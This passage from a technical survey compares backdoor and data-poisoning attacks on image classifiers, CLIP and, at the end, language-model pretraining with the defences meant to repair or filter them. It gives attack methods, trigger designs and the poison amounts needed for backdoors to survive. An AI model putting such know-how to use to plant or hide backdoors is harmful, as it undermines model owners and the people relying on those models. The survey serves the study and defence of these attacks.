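|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97 | 20 → 3 | 23 → 10 | 94 → 91 | 69 → 63 | 83 → 62 |
| Adap-Blend | 56 | 44 → 2 | 44 → 4 | 79 → 76 | 38 → 32 | 37 → 46 |
| Adap-Patch | 75 | 48 → 1 | 66 → 23 | 100 → 98 | 86 → 84 | 29 → 15 |
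| Adv | 46 | 7 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 42 → 31 | 16 → 10 | 31 → 22 |
| Refool | 74 | 3 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 13 → 13 | 3 → 2 | 8 → 8 |
| WaNet | 20 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 18 → 14 | 4 → 4 | 10 → 7 |

With 1% clean data, Pivotal Tuning left Adap-Blend with 79% of its original ASR and Adap-Patch with 64%, compared with 21% for BadNets. The sample design seems to have helped, since all three attacks used the same number of poisoned images. But the benefit disappeared with 2.5% clean data, when Pivotal Tuning left none of the six attacks above 5%. Adv did poorly on ImageNet, even though its borrowed features should have protected it most there, since they belong to a class that the network has to recognise.

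Fine-Pruning raised Adap-Blend's ASR from 56% to 79% and Adap-Patch's from 75% to 100%. This may be because the correctly labelled triggered images had trained the network to suppress its response to the trigger. The defender's clean images contain no triggers, so fine-tuning on them could remove this suppression before it removes the backdoor. Each result comes from a single run, however, so chance could account for part of the rise.

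These results fit the other evidence on Adap-Blend. Its ASR averaged 49% after Zhao and colleagues' eight defences, well below Blend's 72%. An attack that evades data filters well does not necessarily survive repair well.

### Cover samples and the search for a trigger

*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines a different weakness, that a network that has learned a patch usually also responds to damaged or altered versions of it, which the paper calls fuzzy triggers. This makes the attack reliable, but it also helps a defender reconstruct the trigger, because any approximate copy is enough.

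To prevent this, the attacker adds cover samples, which are images that contain an altered trigger but keep their true label. The poisoned images train the network to classify images with the exact trigger as "aeroplane", while the cover samples train it to ignore similar patterns. The randomly warped images in WaNet's noise mode are an earlier version of this idea.

Qiu and colleagues measure the result with a score called exclusivity:

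$$\text{Excl} = 1 - \left(\frac{\|\delta_{\max}\|_2}{\|\delta_b\|_2}\right)^{(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change to the trigger that still activates the backdoor, $\delta_b$ is the largest change that the range of pixel values allows, $N$ is the number of pixels in the trigger, and $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the trigger's lowest and highest possible values. For a nine-pixel patch with values between 0 and 1, the exponent is 3. If the backdoor tolerates changes of up to 80% of $\delta_b$, its exclusivity is $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$. If it tolerates only 50%, its exclusivity is 0.88. When exclusivity is near 1, slight noise in the image can stop the trigger from working.

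Cover samples and Adap-Blend both put triggers on correctly labelled images, but for nearly opposite purposes. An Adap-Blend network trains on fragments of the trigger but must respond to the full one, so its backdoor has to generalise from one version to another. Cover samples are meant to suppress that kind of generalisation.

Qiu and colleagues report that their method helped four older attacks evade seven defences with almost no loss of ASR or accuracy. However, they consider both an attacker who supplies only data and one who trains the model for the victim and can add terms to the loss as well as cover samples. They expect the victim to use defences such as Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and MOTH, which retrains a model on reconstructed triggers, mainly against the second attacker. Success against those defences therefore does not establish that cover samples alone can make a backdoor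 survive repair.

The principle protects a backdoor only against a defender who needs to find the trigger. Fine-tuning, Pivotal Tuning and most pruning methods use clean images without searching for a trigger, so a more precise trigger poses no obvious difficulty for them. Consistent with this, plain fine-tuning reduced WaNet's ASR to 2% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, even though WaNet was designed with a narrowly defined trigger.

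### Scattering the trigger

Lukas and Kerschbaum designed trigger scattering to defeat their own repair method. The attacker divides a trigger into several small parts and puts only one on each poisoned image. The parts differ enough that the network should learn a separate detector for each. At test time, the attacker puts several parts on the same image.

A repair may weaken each detector without eliminating it, and the remaining effects add up. Suppose a trigger must raise the aeroplane score by 3 points to change the prediction for a bird. Before repair, each part of the trigger adds 4 points, so any one of them is enough. After repair, each part adds only 0.5 points, but eight parts together add 4, so the attack still succeeds. A defender who tested the parts one at a time would see each of them fail and conclude that the backdoor had gone.

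After Pivotal Tuning with 5% of the training set as clean data, the attack kept an ASR of at least 35% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The six published attacks fell to 3% or less under the same conditions. Lukas and Kerschbaum explain the difference in the same way as the example. They say the model weakly associated each part with the target class, and these associations survived the repair.

The attack also used 1,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, whereas the published attacks used 50 or 500. Poisoning more images makes backdoors harder for Pivotal Tuning to remove, but this probably does not explain the whole difference. Pivotal Tuning could repair a BadNets model trained on 2,000 poisoned images within the 2-point limit, using only 1% clean data. On ImageNet, trigger scattering used 4,000 poisoned images, the same number as the three dirty-label attacks that Pivotal Tuning removed.

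Trigger scattering is therefore better evidence than Adap-Blend that an attacker can improve survival through data alone. It relies on redundancy rather than on hiding the poisoned samples among benign ones. However, the same researchers' calibrated trigger inversion found these backdoors easily. A repair that widens the gap a trigger has to close, as logit-margin repulsion does, would be a natural defence to try because it would require more of the weakened parts to act together.

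### Samples near class boundaries

The attack that Feng and colleagues published in December 2025, called Eminence, uses the sparsely populated regions of latent space between classes. They argue that relabelling a few samples there can move the boundary a long way without affecting many clean images. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of two classes, the ambiguous band between them contains every feature vector $z$ for which

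$$\left|\left\langle z - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2},\; \mu_1-\mu_2 \right\rangle\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker computes one faint trigger that gives all triggered images similar features, whatever they show. Feng and colleagues expect these features to lie between the classes, because a trigger that favoured one class would work less well on images from the others. They assume this balance in their proof rather than deriving it.

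In a second part of their theory, Feng and colleagues aim to show that a handful of poisoned images can capture the whole band while hardly changing accuracy, but their own bounds limit how much this can explain. Let $\rho$ be the total change that the poison makes to the weights and $R$ the greatest length of a feature vector. The gap between two class scores can then change by at most $2R\rho$, and $\rho$ is proportional to the poisoning rate. Feng and colleagues use this limit to show that few clean images change class. The same limit applies to triggered images, so the poison can only capture those that already lie within about $2R\rho$ of the boundary. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that distance should be very small. The trigger itself must then move an image most of the way out of its own class, with the poison adding only the small remaining change in the scores.

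The proof also bounds the chance of failure by $e^{-ck}$, where $k$ is the number of poisoned images and the constant $c$ is at most 1/8. Even with $c = 1/8$, the bound for five images is 54%. Feng and colleagues' experiments show much higher success with five to ten images than this bound guarantees, so the theory does not explain how strong the attack is.

A simple way to measure how much the poison contributes is to show the trigger to a model trained without any. Feng and colleagues report no such test, though some of their results suggest it is needed. The clean-label version of their attack reached an ASR of 99.8% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 0.01% poisoning rate, or about five correctly labelled images. Lukas and Kerschbaum needed 750 images for their clean-label BadNets attack to reach 60%. ASR also rose steeply as Feng and colleagues strengthened the trigger, as it would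 if the trigger could fool a clean model.

The claim that Eminence resists repair rests on tests against three defences, after which the attack success rate stayed above 85%. One, ABL, acts during training, so only FT-SAM and NAD test reconstruction. The paper tested no pruning method and set no limit on accuracy loss. FT-SAM and NAD both fine-tune on clean images, which is unlikely to remove a weakness that clean models share. I-BAU would be a more informative test, because Eminence's trigger is a single disturbance added to every image, and I-BAU trains models to resist that kind of disturbance.

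Feng and colleagues claim a loss of accuracy below 0.5%, but their results include losses of up to 7.6 points on Tiny ImageNet. One altered image in 10,000 is unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the clean and poisoned models may have differed in other ways. Feng and colleagues also rate WaNet as resistant to mitigation, but several defences tested by Zhao and colleagues removed it almost completely.

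### Filtering the training data

A victim of a poison-only attack usually still has the training data, so they can look for the poisoned samples, delete them and train a new model. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its filter with eight others. The table gives the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each filter found at a 1% poisoning rate, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the percentage of benign images that each filter wrongly flagged in the Adap-Blend test.

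| Filter | Blend | Adap-Blend | LC | Benign images flagged, Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 91.8 | 90.4 | 95.8 | 21.5 |
| SCAn | 96.4 | Failed | Failed | – |
| Beatrix | 96.2 | 40.8 | 100 | 3.7 |
| FLARE | 97.8 | 1.0 | 100 | 9.9 |
| AGPD | 97.8 | 97.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| CT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5.6 |
| SPECTRE | 99.8 | 83.4 | 100 | 0.2 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 72.8 | 64.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| SCR | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 3.6 |

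Adap-Blend evades several of these filters, as Qi and colleagues designed it to. FLARE and CT found nearly all of Blend's poisoned images but almost none of Adap-Blend's, and SCAn could not identify the poisoned class. SPECTRE did fairly well, but Yang and colleagues had given it the target class and the number of poisoned images. LC was much easier to find, although AGPD and SCAn failed against it.

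SCR needs about 30 trusted images per class. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the features $h_i$ of each image. They then approximate $h_i$ as closely as possible with a weighted average of the features $h_j^r$ of trusted images that have the same label:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \Big\|h_i - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j^r\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to } \alpha_j \ge 0,\; \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

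The residual is the part of an image's features that SCR can't reproduce. For example, suppose two trusted aeroplane images have features (2, 0) and (4, 0), a benign aeroplane image has (4, 0) and a poisoned image has (3, 1). The benign and poisoned images are both 1 away from the class average of (3, 0), so a filter that measures this distance can't separate them. With $\lambda$ set to zero, SCR reproduces the benign image exactly but leaves a residual of (0, 1) for the poisoned one.

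An image of a rare kind of aeroplane can also leave a large residual, so SCR looks for a direction in which many residuals from the same class are shifted together, as they would be if the images shared a trigger. It then picks out classes with an unusually strong shift and flags their images that lie far enough along that direction. When Yang and colleagues used the size of the residual instead of its direction, average detection fell from 99.7% to 70.2% across the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and from 99.8% to 25.5% across the nine on Tiny ImageNet.

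SCR also found 99.8% of Adap-Blend's poisoned images on CIFAR-100 and 98.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Adap-Blend's triggered images therefore mix with the target class too closely for cluster searches and class averages to detect them, but their features still differ in a common way. This agrees with the evidence from Pivotal Tuning. LC is missing from the results for these two datasets because it never reached the 80% ASR that Yang and colleagues required. It had similarly failed on CIFAR-100 for Zhao and colleagues.

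In the CIFAR-10 test with Adap-Blend, the filter removed roughly 1,770 benign images along with 493 of the 500 poisoned ones. After filtering and retraining, CIFAR-10 models had an average accuracy of 94.6%, only slightly lower than the 95.0% for models trained on the original clean data. Their average ASR was 0.5%. Removing the same number of images from each class at random left ASR at 94%.

SCR's published tests include two other attacks with correctly labelled triggered images, TaCT and WaNet, and SCR found at least 99.6% of their poisoned images on every dataset. The tests do not include BELT, trigger scattering or Eminence. Trigger scattering might be harder for SCR because several distinct triggers could shift the residuals in several directions, while SCR estimates only one direction per class. Eminence could be harder still, since five poisoned images among 5,000 provide little evidence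 of a common shift, and the smallest group of poisoned images in SCR's tests had 50.

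## Optimising poisoned samples on a substitute model

A poison-only attacker can't add Venom's $L_2$ to the victim's loss, but might be able to choose images that lead ordinary training to a similar result. To do so, the attacker must predict how the images will change a network they can't see. Researchers have approached this problem by training a substitute for the victim's model, often called a surrogate, and adjusting the poisoned images according to how it responds. The three methods below are designed to plant triggers in networks the attacker has not trained, but none optimises for survival after repair.

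### Training and repair as nested problems

Let $\delta$ be the changes the attacker makes to the training images, $G$ the function that adds the trigger at test time, $t$ the target class and $C$ the defender's clean images. The survival problem set out earlier then becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(G(x);\theta_R),\, t)\big], \qquad \theta_R = R(\theta_T, C), \qquad \theta_T \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i).$$

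Here $\theta_T$ are the weights after training and $\theta_R$ the weights after repair. To improve the images by gradient descent, the attacker needs

$$\frac{dL}{d\delta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_R}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta_R}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \delta}.$$

The last factor contains the response of every weight to every altered pixel value. For 500 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, that is about 17 trillion numbers. The attacker could avoid storing them by working backwards through training, but would have to go back through about 31,000 updates (80 epochs in batches of 128 images) after each change to the images. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) call the direct calculation intractable for deep networks, even without a repair step.

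Many sets of weights fit the same training data, and the random seed, training method and architecture determine which set the victim's model has. A poisoned image that works well against one set may have little effect on another. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) classifies poisoning as a problem with "multiple inner minima", a type that is hard to solve even in theory.

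Repair adds a step that the attacker knows even less about. Some defences also have no useful derivative because they make discrete decisions. Pruning either removes a neuron or keeps it, and Neural Cleanse changes the model only if it flags a class. A small change to an image usually has no effect on either decision, but occasionally flips one.

### Gradient matching

In Sleeper Agent, the trigger is a visible patch that never appears in the training data. The attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled training images of the target class, and later puts the patch on images from one source class. If the source class is birds and the target class is aeroplanes, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the network's loss on patched birds with "aeroplane" as the label. The attacker wants the victim's training on the altered images to lower this loss.

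Souri and colleagues replace the nested problem with a comparison of two gradients on the substitute:

$$A = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary loss on the poisoned images. When $A$ is small, a training step that fits those images also makes the network more likely to classify patched birds as aeroplanes. For a network with two weights, suppose $\nabla L_{\text{adv}} = (3, 4)$. A poisoned image with the gradient $(4, 3)$ gives $A = 1 - 24/25 = 0.04$, so a small step on it teaches the backdoor almost as well as a step on $L_{\text{adv}}$ itself. An image with the gradient $(4, -3)$ gives $A = 1$, and a small step on it has almost no effect on the backdoor.

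This comparison holds only near the weights at which the attacker makes it, but the victim's network passes through many other weights during training. A substitute trained on clean data is a particularly poor guide because the poison changes how the victim's network trains. When Souri and colleagues periodically retrained the substitute on the poisoned images, ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 63% to 85%, with 1% of the training images altered. In a comparison under the same restrictions, two older clean-label attacks averaged about 4% and Sleeper Agent 80%. The results ranged from near-total success to very little, depending on the pair of classes.

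### Poisons for the worst retrained model

He and colleagues try to allow for the victim's unknown solution. Ideally, the attacker would consider every model that fits the poisoned data, find the one in which the attack works worst, and improve the images for that model. Since nobody can search all these models, He and colleagues search close to one of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} Q(\theta^* + v), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D_\delta).$$

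$Q$ is the attacker's loss, $D_\delta$ is the training set with the poison in it, and $v$ is the small change to the substitute's weights that weakens the attack most. The defence FT-SAM uses the same idea, but the defender looks for the weight change that most damages performance on clean images.

He and colleagues added this step to several attacks. It raised Sleeper Agent's ASR from 91.8% to 97.1% when the victim used the same architecture and ordinary training. When the permitted change to each pixel was halved, the step raised ASR from 31.5% to 49.3%. ASR still varied with the victim's training method, at 85.3% with sharpness-aware minimisation and 76.5% with Mix-Up, which blends pairs of training images. Averaging over many substitutes gave comparable success but took much longer to compute.

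Of the published approximations described here, this one comes closest to accounting for repair, because repair also changes a trained model's weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, a backdoor that tolerates the worst small change might survive it. But He and colleagues search around the substitute's weights, not the victim's, and a defence such as feature shift tuning deliberately moves a model much farther than plain fine-tuning does. Their main experiments vary the victim's training and architecture but do not test whether the backdoor survives repair of the finished model.

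### Triggers made from the target class

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, avoid the nested problem. Their attacker doesn't try to predict the victim's training at all, and instead computes a trigger that should be easy for almost any network to associate with the target class:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sub}}(x+\delta),\, t\big).$$

$D_t$ contains clean images of the target class, $f_{\text{sub}}$ is the substitute, and $\Delta$ limits how visible the trigger can be. The substitute already classifies these images correctly, so minimising the loss further produces a pattern that raises its confidence that an aeroplane is an aeroplane. The attacker adds this pattern to a few correctly labelled aeroplanes in the training data, then adds a stronger copy to other images at test time.

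Zeng and colleagues describe the trigger as pointing towards the inside of the target class. To find that direction, the attacker needs examples of the class and some related public images, but not the rest of the victim's data. Altering 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gave an ASR of 97.4%, and altering 50 of the 100,000 in Tiny ImageNet gave 85.8%.

A trigger this effective might also fool a network that never saw the poison, as with Eminence. Narcissus reports an ASR of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, which would rule this out if Zeng and colleagues measured it with their trigger. They don't specify the trigger, and a model with an error rate of 4.4% would assign about 0.5% of ordinary images to any one wrong class even without a trigger.

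### Transfer from substitute to victim

The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10 before any defence. Sleeper Agent and its sharpness-aware version altered 1% of the training images, and Narcissus altered 0.05%.

| Attack | Substitute | Victim | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 85.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 29.1% |
| Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18 | VGG11 | 32.0% |
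| Sleeper Agent | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | 57.5% |
| Sharpness-aware Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 97.1% |
| Sharpness-aware Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 37.6% |
| Sharpness-aware Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18 | VGG11 | 37.4% |
| Sharpness-aware Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer (pretrained) | 26.3% |
| Narcissus | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 97.4% |
| Narcissus | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | 99.6% |
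| Narcissus | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | 100% |
| Narcissus | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-18 | 82.1% |

A new random seed does limited damage to Sleeper Agent, but poisons made on a ResNet-18 lose more than half of their effect on a different architecture. Those made on a VGG11 did better when the victim was a ResNet-18. Using several architectures as substitutes, none of them the victim's, raised the average to 53.6%. Searching for the worst nearby weights helped less, adding between 2 and 7 points on unfamiliar architectures. (Elsewhere, He and colleagues report 94.3% for VGG11 with the same dataset and limits. They state that all their poisons came from ResNet-18, but the higher figure would make more sense if the substitute was also a VGG11.)

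Narcissus transferred far better than Sleeper Agent, and a matching architecture gave it no advantage. This is probably because networks trained to recognise aeroplanes learn many of the same features, whatever their design. Sleeper Agent's changes have to steer a network towards an arbitrary patch unrelated to aeroplanes, which depends more on that network's own gradients. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Narcissus puts its trigger in the training images and Sleeper Agent leaves its patch out of them.

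### Tests after reconstruction

Souri and colleagues tested one reconstruction defence that changes the model, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). At the lowest pruning threshold they report, ANP reduced ASR from 85% to 51% but also cut accuracy from 92.3% to 80.1%. At the next threshold, ASR was 28% and accuracy 71.8%. They conclude that ANP can't remove the backdoor without ruining the model. However, accuracy fell by more than 10 points at every threshold they report, so we can't tell from these results how much of the backdoor would survive a repair with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Wu and Wang lost far less accuracy when they used ANP against other attacks. Sleeper Agent may be unusually hard to prune, or the thresholds may have been too high. Repairing a BadNets model in the same way would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

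Souri and colleagues used Neural Cleanse only as a detector, and it never flagged the target class.

There is more evidence on Narcissus. Zeng and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning with 1,000 clean images, and ASR stayed between 90.8% and 96.5% while accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. Higher learning rates destroyed the model. I-BAU worked better but erratically. The trigger still had some effect after 100 rounds, whereas one round removes most other backdoors that work on every class. As the rounds continued, the patterns that I-BAU found and unlearned began to look like recognisable objects, and accuracy fell. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the network depends on the trigger's features as much as on ordinary ones. They also suggest that the trigger may activate the same neurons as images of the target class. Zhao and colleagues later proposed a similar explanation.

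*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* contains a less favourable test for the attacker, in which the defender had 5% of the training set as clean data. These are its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | No defence: accuracy, ASR | Fine-Pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.4%, 100% | 92.7%, 1.9% | 88.8%, 1.8% |
| Blend | 94.6%, 99.8% | 92.5%, 10.6% | 87.7%, 1.4% |
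| Narcissus | 94.2%, 99.4% | 88.6%, 50.4% | 88.4%, 32.8% |

Narcissus survived far better than the older attacks, but Fine-Pruning cut its ASR by about half and NAD cut it by more. Fine-Pruning also reduced accuracy by 5.6 points in the Narcissus model and only 1.6 in the BadNets model, as one would expect if the backdoor shares neurons with the clean task. The NAD results show no sign of this sharing, because NAD reduced accuracy by about the same amount in the Narcissus and BadNets models and by more in the Blend model. These results count against Zeng and colleagues' claim that any attempt to remove the trigger must hurt accuracy first.

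Wu and colleagues' *BackdoorBench* includes none of these three methods among its 20 attacks, so its many repair results can't fill the gaps. The benchmark leaves out attacks with many steps or settings because their results are hard to reproduce, which may explain the omission.

### What this implies for matching activations

Neurons have different roles in separately trained networks, so an attacker can't use a substitute to identify the neurons that an attack like Venom would need in the victim's network. Suppose the victim's network is identical to the four-neuron example except that C and D have swapped places, along with their connections to the class scores. It classifies every image the same way, but an attacker who tuned images to raise the third neuron would strengthen "bird". Four neurons have 24 possible orders, and a layer of 512 has more than $10^{1000}$.

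Comparing whole layers avoids this problem. If a triggered bird and a real aeroplane both produce the activations (0, 0.1, 2.0, 0.2), the distance between them is zero, and reordering the neurons doesn't change it. But separately trained networks also differ in which features they learn, so two images that produce the same activations in one network may produce different ones in another.

Earlier attacks that matched features did badly when the victim trained from scratch. In the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker alters images of the target class until their features resemble those of triggered images from another class. Its ASR averaged 4% in Souri and colleagues' comparison. In tests by He and colleagues on CIFAR-10, two related methods that aim to make a network misclassify one chosen image succeeded at most 4% of the time, while gradient matching succeeded 73% of the time at the same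 poisoning rate.

Perfect matching would also defeat its own purpose. Let $h$ be an image's features, $p$ the network's predicted probabilities, $y$ the correct answer written as a vector, and $W$ the final classifier's weights. The gradient for those weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p-y)\,h^\top.$$

If a poisoned image labelled "aeroplane" has the same features as a benign aeroplane, it also produces the same gradient for the final classifier, which learns nothing more from it than from the benign image. The same applies to earlier layers if their activations match too. For the network to learn the trigger, the poisoned images must therefore produce different activations from benign ones at some stage of training, and the activations must come to match later. Venom produces this match by correcting the weights throughout training, whereas a poison-only attacker has to hope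 that ordinary training will produce it.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* also reports three attempts to build a desired internal property into the poison. After training, its defence discards the side branch that has absorbed the backdoor. The attacker knows the defence, the architecture and the clean data, and optimises the poisoned images together with a substitute model. The pre-defence figures appear to come from that substitute.

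| What the attacker aimed for | ASR before the defence | ASR after it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images that the network learns slowly | 99.99% | 0% |
| Poisoned images that the side branch fails to learn | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Poisoned images with features like those of benign images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The researchers conclude that the optimised triggers transfer poorly to a network that starts from new random weights. Their experiment doesn't separate poor transfer from the effect of the defence, because they don't report training a new network on the same poison without the defence. The backdoor may have failed to transfer, or it may have transferred and then been removed with the side branch. In the second attack, the victim's side branch still absorbed the poisoned images early in training, so at least some of the backdoor transferred, but the property meant to keep it out of the side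 branch did not.

The feature-matching attack is the closest of the three to Zhao and colleagues' suggestion, but its published objective compares each poisoned image with its own unaltered version, so a triggered bird should resemble a clean bird, not an aeroplane. The network then has to give different labels to images with similar features, which may be why the substitute's accuracy was only 75.6%. All three tests used a defence that acts during training, so they don't show what would happen if a defender repaired a finished model.

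### The case for and against a solution

Narcissus is the best evidence that poisoned data alone can produce a backdoor that survives these defences. Its attacker controls neither the training nor the choice of architecture, yet the backdoor withstood Fine-Pruning and NAD better than older ones and kept most of its ASR after pruning in Grond's tests, although it wasn't designed to survive those defences. Its trigger uses features that separately trained networks seem to share, so it doesn't require matching individual neurons. Attacks on networks trained from scratch looked close to hopeless until gradient matching raised ASR from about 4% to 80% with only an approximate solution to the nested problem. A rough approximation of the repair step might likewise be enough to optimise a backdoor that survives it.

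Poisoned samples optimised on a substitute model may not survive repair, because the attacker must finalise the images before the defender chooses a repair method. Gradient matching loses much of its effect when only the architecture changes, and repair adds a second unknown. A trigger made of class features avoids some of this loss, but FT-SAM still removed most of the Narcissus backdoor in the Grond tests. On one network, Grond's similar trigger also failed against FT-SAM unless the attacker had edited the weights during training.

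Every successful repair will reduce accuracy if the network can't ignore such a trigger without losing the features it uses to recognise aeroplanes. But the defender may only need the network to give those features less weight when they appear as a faint pattern over a picture of a bird. NAD's results suggest that this is at least partly possible, since the method removed two-thirds of the Narcissus backdoor with about the same loss of accuracy as in the BadNets model.

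## Larger models and later clean training

Most of the backdoors so far were in small classifiers, which an owner can retrain cheaply. Retraining a large model after discovering poison may cost too much. Its training data usually comes from the web, and nobody can check more than a small part of it. When developers adapt a large model to new tasks, they train it further on clean data, which can weaken a backdoor even if nobody suspects it is there.

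### A backdoor for every class

An attacker who poisons a web dataset with 1,000 classes may not know which class will matter to the model's eventual users. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) estimate that planting a separate backdoor for each class would require altering more than a tenth of the data. Their dirty-label attack instead plants one backdoor that can make the model classify any image as any class.

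The attacker passes labelled images through a public substitute model and finds the 30 directions in its latent space that best separate the classes. Each class then gets a 30-bit code. If $\mu_y$ is the average position of class $y$ along these directions and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all classes, then

$$b_i(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (\mu_y - \bar\mu)_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

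The trigger for a class is its code, drawn as a grid of black and white squares in the corner of the image.

Similar classes get similar codes. Suppose there were only four bits, and huskies had the code 1001, malamutes 1000 and airliners 0110. A network that learns the husky trigger has also learned most of the malamute trigger, because three of the four squares match. To test this, Schneider and colleagues poisoned a single image in each of 100 classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As that amount rose, ASR on the 100 classes climbed from almost zero to more than 70%. When each class had its own random patch, poisoning the other classes made no difference.

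They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet-1K and gave the defender 1% of the clean data, or about 12,800 images. The table gives ASR averaged over all 1,000 target classes. The last column is for the random patches, which had almost no effect with 5,000 poisoned images or fewer.

| Defence | Universal, 2,000 poisoned images | Universal, 5,000 | Universal, 8,000 | Random patches, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
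| None | 80.1% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 70.3% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 73.5% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| NAD | 73.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 70.1% | 95.1% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

Fine-tuning lowered ASR by 9.8 points with 2,000 poisoned images but by only 1.0 point with 5,000 (five per class). More poison therefore made the backdoor more durable, as it did against Pivotal Tuning.

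However, the defences were mild. Schneider and colleagues stopped each one once accuracy fell by 2 points, and they report that a looser limit would have removed more of the backdoor. To stay within the limit, they had to cut the pruning rate to 0.1%. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 channels, so 0.1% is less than one channel if taken literally. The Fine-Pruning result is therefore probably close to a second fine-tuning result. Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to this attack because no single class stands out when every class is a target.

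The shared codes also don't seem to protect the backdoor from removal. The random patches share nothing between classes, yet with 8,000 poisoned images they survived slightly better than the universal triggers. The codes reduce the number of poisoned images the attacker needs, but both backdoors may be hard to remove because of the number of target classes or the way the victim trained the model. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's ImageNet tests, fine-tuning with the same network, the same share of clean data and the same accuracy limit cut a BadNets backdoor's success rate from 97% to 23%. That backdoor had one target class, and they had added it to a network already trained on clean images.

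Fine-tuning did remove the universal backdoor when more clean data was available. Completely removing the version with 2,000 poisoned images, while keeping within the 2-point limit, took about 40% of the training set, or 512,466 images. A defender with that many trusted images might get equally good results by training a new model on them. Schneider and colleagues did not test Pivotal Tuning, although two of them had developed it. Pivotal Tuning removed single-target backdoors from ImageNet models with far less clean data, so it is the obvious defence to try next.

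The attack also weakened as the number of classes grew. With 12,000 poisoned images, mean ASR was 99.7% on a dataset of 2,000 classes, 91.8% on 4,000 and 47.3% on 6,000. The largest dataset had 7.8 million images, with two poisoned images per class. Schneider and colleagues ran their defences only on the 1,000-class models.

### CLIP

OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP was trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Training even its smallest version takes tens of hours on hundreds of graphics processors, so Lukas and Kerschbaum planted backdoors in a published copy by fine-tuning it on poisoned images. They then tried to repair it with Pivotal Tuning, using 1% of the training set as clean data.

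Most of the backdoors survived when the accuracy loss was limited to 2 points. For many attacks, a full repair reduced accuracy more than it did on a ResNet-18, with losses of up to 8 points in some cases. CLIP classified 73% of the test images correctly, so an 8-point loss would leave it at about 65%. Under Zhao and colleagues' 10-point limit, that would count as a successful repair.

The same backdoors were easy to detect. This is a little surprising, because Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector depends on the repair, which had mostly failed. A partial repair may be enough, since the detector only has to find a pattern that affects the two models differently.

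Lukas and Kerschbaum conclude that attacks on larger models and datasets are harder to remove but easier to detect. CLIP differs from their other networks in design and training as well as size, so size may not be the cause. Min and colleagues also found backdoors hard to remove from Swin, another pretrained network. Neither experiment shows what would happen if the poison were in the original web data, where a real attacker would be most likely to put it.

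Easy detection is also less helpful for a large model than for a small one, because the large model's owner may then have to choose between an expensive new training run and a repair that lowers accuracy by several points.

### Poisoned documents in language models

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage.

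Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were also trained on more text, because developers usually increase the two together. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant it and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

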